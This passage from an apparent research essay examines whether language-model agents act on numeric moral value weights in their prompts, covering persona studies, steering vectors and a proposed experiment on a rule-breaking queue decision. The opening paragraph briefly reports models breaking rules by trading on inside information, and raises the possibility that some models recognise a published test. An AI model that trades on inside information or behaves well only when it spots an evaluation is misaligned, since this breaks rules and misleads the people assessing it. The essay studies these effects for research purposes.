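Neither control shows how far its result extends. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), researchers reworded a scenario that tempts an agent to trade on inside information. Changing the names of the stock, the tools or the manager had weak to moderate effects on how often four models broke the rules (0.11–0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1). Changing the surface wording or sentence structure had strong effects (above 0.53). Three other models never broke the rules in 27,000 reworded trials. The researchers note that these models may have a robust objection to insider trading, or may have learned to recognise a published test. In either case, shuffling the Care weight would appear to have no effect.

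Different versions of a model can also have opposite defaults. In the fair-end centipede game described earlier, GPT-5.1 always passed unless it had a profile. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, ended the game from the third turn onwards. A profile meant to increase generosity would have no room to increase passing in GPT-5.1 but a lot of room in GPT-5.4. The number of runs needed may also differ between models. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the stability of repeated moral answers under the same persona varied more than tenfold across 15 models. The size of the differences between personas varied much less across the models.

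Lekkerkerker's results show that testing a single model could be misleading. Lekkerkerker gave the same 64 verbal profiles to three small models and measured how often each model's actions contradicted its stated values. These contradictions fell with 45 of the profiles for Qwen 2.5-3B, but with only 16 for Gemma 2-2B and 13 for Llama 3.2-1B. Safder and colleagues ran their placebo test on one model in one market scenario, and they limit their conclusion to that setting.

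### What the controls can still refute

These problems make it hard to prove how an agent uses its profile. Proving that the numbers alone determine its behaviour, for example, would require ruling out every other cause. But the controls can still refute strong claims, such as the claim that the agent ignores the numbers, because that takes only one clear counterexample.

| Claim about an agent in a given task | Result that refutes it |
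|---|---|
| The numbers are ignored | Shuffling the weights changes behaviour when the text stays the same |
| The persona text is irrelevant | Swapping two matched agents' weights, with their texts kept, does not fully reverse the gap between them |
| Numbers always override text | The agent follows its text when its weights point the other way |
| The numbers add nothing to this text | Deleting them changes behaviour, and replacing them with irrelevant numbers has the same effect as deleting them |
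| The profile has no effect | Removing it changes behaviour, and a placebo profile does not restore the original behaviour |

In the earlier invented result, swapping the weights reduced the gap from 55 points to 35. With enough runs to rule out chance, that result refutes both of the first two claims. When the text-first agent keeps the rule with weights C and text a, that refutes the third.

Schnell's ratings are a published counterexample to the first claim, though they come from changing the scores rather than shuffling them. With the definitions fixed, low scores produced far less agreement than balanced ones. However, this result covers only one model's stated agreement. The share of supporting actions stayed nearly constant, so the claim could still hold for what the model does.

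## Which tests can tell weights from words?

The most direct test changes the size of the weights but keeps their order. This should change the behaviour of an agent that treats the numbers as quantities, but not of one that uses them only to pick the top value. Researchers can also estimate an agent's weights from its choices, check whether the choices fit any ranking, change the words around the numbers, or examine the model's internal state. No single method rules out every other explanation, so a good experiment would combine several.

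### Changing the size but not the order

Suppose the invented queue agent breaks the rule with probability

P(break rule) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w_care − w_authority)))

where w_care and w_authority are its weights, and β sets how strongly the difference between them affects the choice. At β = 0, the agent ignores the weights and breaks the rule half the time. At a very large β, it almost always follows the larger weight. Take β = 2. With Care 0.8 and Authority 0.2, the difference is 0.6, so P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%. The table compares this graded agent with one that reads only the top label.

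| Care, Authority | Graded agent | Top-label agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 77% | 77% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 60% | 77% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 23% | 23% |

Only the middle row distinguishes the two. With 200 runs in each of the first two rows, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the graded agent's 17-point drop would be easy to detect.

The reverse test switches which weight is larger but barely changes the size of either. Swapping weights of 0.51 and 0.49 lowers the graded agent's rate only from 51% to 49%, but it lowers the top-label agent's rate from 77% to 23%.

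A real model also has a default behaviour, which one can represent by adding a constant b:

log odds of breaking the rule = b + β(w_care − w_authority)

The constant changes all three rates but not their spacing on this scale. Whatever b and β are, a graded agent's log odds should fall half as much between the first and second rows as between the second and third.

An agent that follows its weights very consistently needs a further test. With equal stakes, it breaks the rule every time at care weights of both 0.8 and 0.6, just as a consistent top-label agent would. The researcher therefore has to vary the stakes too. If g is the harm that breaking the rule prevents and l is the seriousness of the breach, the term in brackets becomes w_care × g − w_authority × l. For g = 1 and l = 2, this is 0.4 when the care weight is 0.8 and −0.2 when it is 0.6, so an agent that consistently follows its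 weights now breaks the rule only at 0.8.

Even if an agent's behaviour changes smoothly with the weights, the model could be inferring a persona from them and acting on that. One test is to replace each number with a phrase of similar strength, such as "you put care slightly ahead of authority" for 0.6, and compare the agent's behaviour. If both forms produce the same rates of behaviour, the number may be working as shorthand for the phrase. If the agent distinguishes 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 but treats the corresponding phrases alike, the numbers convey something that the phrases don't.

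### Recovering weights from choices

Researchers can also record an agent's choices in many situations and work backwards to the weights that best explain them, known as revealed weights. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* does this for its 24 profiles. The agents saw the intended weights of these profiles only as prose.

Three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) played three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner. In one game, players can contribute to a shared fund. In another, they risk a loss if they contribute too little, and in the third, they draw on a resource that can run out. Choices also affect an environmental score that is separate from the players' earnings. The researchers assumed that an agent values an outcome at

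U = θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E

up to a fixed scale. Here X is the agent's earnings, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental score. The weight θₘ applies to money, and θₐ is the share of it that goes to the partner's earnings. A positive θ_eq penalises inequality, and a negative one rewards it. The sizes of θₘ, θ_eq and θ_env add up to 1. Without that condition, doubling every weight and halving β would predict the same choices.

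The researchers connected values with choices using the Boltzmann rule, which makes the probability of action a proportional to exp(βqₐ), where qₐ is the action's expected value. With two actions, this reduces to the queue formula. They also allowed for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the previous action, and random lapses. For example, an agent that fails to plan ahead might contribute little to the shared fund, and under a simpler model this would look like selfishness.

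The recovered weights broadly followed the intended ones, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games. But intermediate strengths were recovered less clearly, as the averages for money show.

| Intended weight on money | Average recovered weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.085 |
| 1/3 | 0.471 |
| 1/2 | 0.484 |
| 1 | 0.984 |

The agents seem to have treated weights of one third and one half almost alike. But the averages combine profiles that differ in their other weights, so the models may still have distinguished some individual profiles. In a separate set of 15 one-off choice tasks, the two levels were slightly further apart, at 0.293 and 0.346, but both were below their targets.

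The recovered weights also depended on the game. Agents told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.985 in the game with a possible loss, but 0.423 in the shared-resource game. Estimation error doesn't fully explain such gaps, because the recovered weights predicted choices in new scenarios better than the intended weights did, even after the researchers refitted β and the other behavioural settings.

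Rerunning the experiment with numbers in place of prose would show whether the prose caused the loss of detail. If agents given weights of 1/3 and 1/2 now behaved differently, the numbers would have preserved a difference that the prose had lost. If the recovered weights stayed close together, either the models couldn't act on the difference or the games couldn't reveal it. To check the games, the researchers could first have an ordinary program play them using the target weights. If the method failed to recover those weights, the problem would be in the games or the estimation.

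Even good results from the numbers-only version might not carry over to the queue. The games state payoffs as numbers, which a model could multiply by its weights, but nobody gives the queue agent a number for pain. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) estimated models' aversion to inequality from how the models divided money, and found that most split it about equally. Presenting the same decision as a currency exchange made the models more self-interested, while personas had a more limited effect. Revealed weights therefore describe an agent in a particular setting, which includes the wording of the choice.

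### Do the choices fit any ranking?

Before asking which weights an agent uses, one can check whether its choices are consistent with any weights. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no set of numbers can express its judgments, because A would need a higher score for badness than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. Choices that avoid such cycles are called transitive.

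Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models: GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models had no assigned profile and could not reason before answering. Each model read two one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing at a time and chose the worse. Each sentence described a violation of one of seven principles (authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity), which gave 21 pairs of principles. The researchers used six sets of sentences, from more to less severe, and showed every pair in both orders, which produced 12 choice sets per model and 60 in total. They took the probability of each answer from the model's first token instead of sampling answers repeatedly.

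| Test | Requirement | Choice sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | In every pair, the model favours the principle that is higher in a single ranking | 36 of 60 |
| Strict | The model favours it with at least 90% probability | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture | The probabilities fit a mix of several rankings | 13 of 60 |

The mixture test allows a model to use a different ranking for each answer, but some patterns of answers still fail. If a model always picks A as worse than B and B as worse than C, every ranking in the mix must place A as worse than C, so a model that then splits its answers evenly between A and C fails the test.

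GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, passing the weak test in 10 sets and the strict test in 6. DeepSeek passed the weak test in 9 sets and the strict test in none, so it usually had a ranking but followed it loosely. Gemini and Llama never passed the mixture test. Wasson and colleagues conclude that where no ranking fits, the claim that the model weighs moral values isn't warranted.

The models' answers still showed a good deal of order. They passed the weak test in 36 of 60 sets, while random favourites would pass in about one set in 400. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose a favourite in each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them match a ranking of the seven principles. But the order was often fragile. Reversing the presentation of the pairs changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, physical care fell from Grok's worst violation to its second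 mildest.

Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the mixture tests, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in their individual sets. The models may have a more stable ranking that is partly obscured by a bias towards the first or second option, and averaging the two orders would help to remove that bias. But the averages also combined different sentences, so they can't show how much of the instability came from position.

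To test numeric weights in this way, a researcher could give agents seven weights and check whether their choices fit a ranking, whether that ranking is the assigned one, and whether it stays the same when the presentation order changes. The original queue decision is too simple for this test, because preferences can form a cycle only among three or more alternatives. Passing would not prove that the agent weighs anything, since the choices of an agent that always picked the alphabetically first option would also fit a ranking perfectly.

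### What a neutral preference reveals

Telling a model that the user has no preference is a stricter test than telling it what the user prefers, as the phone-case choices that Ren and colleagues studied show. A model told that the user prefers muted colours can pass by picking the muted case. When it is told that the user has no colour preference, it cannot use this shortcut, and its choice shows whether the user's attitude to risk still has an effect.

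That influence can also distort the effect a researcher wants to measure. Ren and colleagues gave five open-weight models 60 choices between a volatile fund and a stable one. They told the models that the user had no colour preference and that the brochure colours were random. High-risk personas chose the volatile fund more often than low-risk ones did, by 95.0 percentage points when that fund had the vivid brochure and by 69.5 points when it had the muted one. The irrelevant colour label therefore changed the estimated effect of the persona by 25.5 points.

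The average combines three models with large gaps and two with almost none. Confusion about the funds probably doesn't explain the gaps, since the models identified the more volatile fund 99% of the time. Telling them to ignore the brochure colours didn't remove the large gaps. Swapping the colours evenly between the funds cancels much of the bias on average, but for four models the estimated effect of the persona was still less than 90% of its size without colour labels.

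The queue decision could include a similar check. Suppose the agent has to file a form for either action, and one of the two forms has the word "care" in its letterhead, which should make no difference. If the Care weight raises rule-breaking much more when the word is on the rule-breaking form than when it is on the other form, part of the weight's apparent effect comes from the agent matching the word to the weight's label.

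### Invented labels

A researcher can replace the familiar words "Care" and "Authority" with invented ones. The prompt might contain "Dax 0.8, Mip 0.2", then define dax as preventing harm to people and mip as respecting rules and rank. In half the runs, the definitions swap places so that the sounds of the words can't favour either action. The comparison prompt should use "Care" and "Authority" with the same definitions, so that only the labels differ.

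A test with invented labels works only if the model applies their definitions. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, checked this on 1,244 questions that gave a word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63.0% of the time. Any experiment with invented labels should therefore include a few comprehension questions.

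Redefining a familiar word is riskier than inventing one. In another test, Wu and Xiao withheld the definitions from questions about an invented company vocabulary. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of the questions about redefined familiar words wrong, compared with 25% for invented words. For GPT-6-astra, the error rates were 37% and 13%. A model that overlooks the definition of "Care" can use the word's usual meaning instead, which it can hardly do with "dax".

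Results from older models also suggest caution about tests that swap definitions. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) swapped the definitions of labels in classification tasks. GPT-4's score fell from 0.35 to 0.17 when it sorted posts about mental health, but only from 0.83 to 0.74 when it judged whether one sentence follows from another. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers conclude that models often rely on their own understanding of a label, particularly in general tasks. GPT-4 declined to answer when they gave it plainly false definitions in the sentence task. A queue agent that read "Care means obeying the rules" might also react to the contradiction instead of using the weight.

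If the weights have the same effect with invented labels, the agent doesn't need the word "Care" to use them. But the definitions are also words, and the agent may use the numbers only to choose which definition to follow. It could also work out that "dax" means care. Ren and colleagues found that a persona's attitude to risk still influenced colour choices when the prompt gave the trait an invented name and conveyed the attitude through examples of behaviour. A test with invented labels therefore also needs several weight levels, so that it covers the size of the numbers as well as the words attached to them.

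### Several wordings of each persona

Each persona in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* had a single wording, so some of the gaps between intended and recovered weights may be due to that wording. Using several paraphrases of each persona reduces this risk. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) used 500 prompts to convey a value, combining five templates with 100 variations of its definition.

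The paraphrases have to be real rewordings. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared several ways of varying the prompts for simulated survey respondents. Varying only the phrasing reduced a measure of mismatch in the answers by 0.059, and varying only the order of the options reduced it by 0.064. Changes to whitespace or punctuation reduced it by less than 0.01. A researcher who only added a comma to text c would therefore learn little about how much the wording matters.

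A rewording can also change the meaning, as the abstract persona from Wang and colleagues did. For text c, "other people's welfare comes first for you" seems close enough to the original, while "you let injured people go first" adds an instruction about the queue. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment could judge whether the versions mean the same thing.

Numeric weights can be paraphrased too. "Care 0.8, Authority 0.2" could become "Care 80%, Authority 20%" or "Care counts four times as much as Authority". An agent that uses the ratio should behave much the same with all three. If its behaviour varies more between these formats than between Care weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the difference between those weights is weak evidence of how it uses them.

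If an effect appears with every paraphrase, a quirk of one sentence is unlikely to have caused it. This makes the estimated effects of both the text and the weights more reliable, but separating the two still requires a crossed design.

### Looking inside the model

Language models represent text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from one layer of the model to the next. Researchers can compare the activations that different prompts produce, or edit them while the model is running.

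Han and colleagues compared the values a model learned in training (intrinsic values) with those its prompt gives it (prompted values). They collected answers to real user questions with an empty system prompt and with one such as "You value Stimulation", followed by a definition. For each condition and each of Schwartz's ten values, they averaged the activations of answers that expressed the value and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. Adding this difference, called a value vector, to the activations while a model writes makes it express the value more. This method is known as steering.

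The intrinsic and prompted vectors partly overlapped. The part that Han and colleagues found only in the prompted vectors made models follow instructions more closely in general, even in tasks such as translation. A value prompt may therefore make the model more compliant as well as making the value more prominent. If the queue agent follows its Care weight, greater compliance may explain some of the effect. Han and colleagues' prompts contained no weights, so it is unknown whether numbers have the same two effects.

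*As X, Do Y* (2026) suggests that models go back to the persona text as they write. With the persona text in the prompt, 16 of 24 continuations contained at least one phrase typical of the assigned persona, and without it, only 1 did. Copying the persona's activations at a single position into another prompt did not reproduce the full behaviour.

Ren and colleagues traced the unwanted influence on phone-case choices to the same kind of rereading. In a language model, attention lets each token draw on earlier ones. When they blocked attention from the option and decision tokens to the description of the user's attitude to risk, the influence on unrelated choices fell by 72–88%. But the attitude's intended effect on risky choices also largely disappeared, because it depended on the same attention links.

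The same technique could test numeric weights. Researchers could block the model's access to the digits "0.8" when it makes the decision in some runs, to the word "Care" in others, and to the persona text in the rest, then see which change has the largest effect. Blocking the digits might have little effect even if the model had used them, because attention may already have combined them with the neighbouring word before the decision.

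*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) shows why a change in behaviour doesn't prove that a particular value caused it. Xu and Sun built one steering vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They used three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A separate model scored each response from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each framework.

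Prompting a model to use one framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's. The two vectors, however, changed both scores in nearly the same way, and sometimes produced word-for-word identical responses. To see why, one can write them as

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

where s is what the vectors share and d is what distinguishes them. The distinguishing part accounted for only 5–8% of each vector's squared length. The shared part closely resembled the effect of telling the model to apply an ethical framework without naming one. Someone who tested only the Kantian vector, and compared it with no steering, could have concluded that it made the model more Kantian when it mostly made the model more inclined to use ethical theory.

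Prompts did separate the frameworks, so this result isn't evidence that models confuse named values in prompts. It does show the need to compare one moral profile with another. If the queue agent breaks the rule more often with "Care 0.8" than with no profile, any moral profile might have had that effect. Giving the high weight to Loyalty or Purity instead would test this. Xu and Sun also set a minimum useful difference in advance and tested whether the actual difference was smaller. Showing that a difference is below that minimum is stronger evidence of similar effects than failing to find a statistically significant difference.

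Steering can produce graded behaviour, but a given setting doesn't correspond to a fixed strength of behaviour. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Persona Dosing*) first measured how strongly a model expressed a trait at different settings, then used those measurements to choose a setting for each target strength. When they targeted sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 in Qwen3-8B, the averages on new questions were 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. A score of 60 required quite different settings for different traits, and across three models, between 6 and 14 of 28 target strengths could not be reached.

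The same may be true of numbers in a prompt. A Care weight of 0.6 and an Authority weight of 0.6 may not influence behaviour equally, and perhaps no number would make a particular model indifferent to an injured person. Someone who needs an agent with a certain balance of values could measure how behaviour responds to each weight and choose the numbers that produce that balance, as Jin and colleagues did with their settings.

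### A feasible experiment

An experiment on the queue decision and similar conflicts could use 29 conditions.

| Part | Conditions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and text | Care weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, or no weights, each with text c, text a or no text | 15 |
| Labels | The four weight levels with definitions, under ordinary or invented labels | 8 |
| Graded phrases | Each weight level written as a phrase, with no numbers | 4 |
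| Placebos | An irrelevant list of weights, or an irrelevant persona text | 2 |

Authority gets the remainder of each weight. The first part contains the crossed design, numbers alone, text alone and the model's default. Placebos can be matched to the profiles in length. In *PsyAgent*, the real and placebo prompts both averaged about 514 tokens, and the two prompts in a pair typically differed by fewer than 3 tokens.

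Each condition would cover 25 scenarios in which helping someone means breaking a rule. Each scenario would have four versions, combining a minor or serious harm with a minor or serious breach. With five wordings of the profile and both orders of the actions, each scenario would need 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 runs. Conditions without a profile would run each prompt five times instead. The 29 conditions would therefore require 29 × 25 × 40 = 29,000 short decisions per model. Five models would require 145,000, which is a lot but realistic for such short prompts.

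The researcher should first run the scenarios without a profile and keep those in which the model breaks the rule between 20% and 80% of the time. This leaves room for the weights to raise or lower that rate, but it limits the conclusions to decisions for which the model has no fixed response.

The main outcome is whether the agent calls a tool to admit the person or to leave the queue alone. In separate runs, the agent would say how much it values care, so that its answers can be compared with its actions. Another 2,000 runs could test an unrelated choice, such as one between two clipboards, with Care weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and a statement that the agent has no colour preference.

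The analysis of the queue experiment can start from the statistical model in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, which gave each person's profile and each scenario its own baseline. The analysis should also let the effect of the weights differ between scenarios.

With four versions of each scenario, a researcher can estimate how much the severity of the harm and the seriousness of the breach each affect the agent's log odds of breaking the rule. The ratio of these two effects is the agent's trade-off rate. The rate itself depends on how the researcher defines a "serious" harm or breach, but the ratio between the rates at two weight levels does not. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have a ratio of 1.5, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 have a ratio of 4. If the agent trades values off as its weights specify, its rate should therefore be about 2.7 times as high with the second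 pair.

To support a claim that the weights have no effect, the researcher should decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, for example those under 5 percentage points. If the weights made no difference in any scenario, the estimated difference between 0.2 and 0.8 across all three text conditions would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is precise enough to rule out an average effect of 5 points.

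| Result | Answer it supports |
|---|---|
| The rate changes by less than 5 points between weight levels, with or without text | The numbers have no important effect in these decisions |
| The weights matter without persona text but not beside it | The text overrides the numbers |
| The rate changes only between Care 0.4 and 0.6 | The numbers only tell the agent which value comes first |
| The rate rises at each weight level, and the graded phrases produce the same rise | The size of the weights matters, but phrases can convey it equally well |
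| The rate rises at each weight level, but only two or three of the graded phrases differ | The numbers convey detail that the phrases lose |
| The trade-off rate changes in proportion to the ratio of the weights | The agent behaves as if it weighs the values as instructed |
| Ordinary labels have an effect, but invented ones with the same definitions don't, although the agent understands them | The familiar value names are necessary for the effect |
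| The Care weight also changes the choice of clipboard | The weights affect more than the values they name, perhaps through an implied persona |

Several of these results can occur together, so the researcher should report the rates for all 15 combinations of weights and text.
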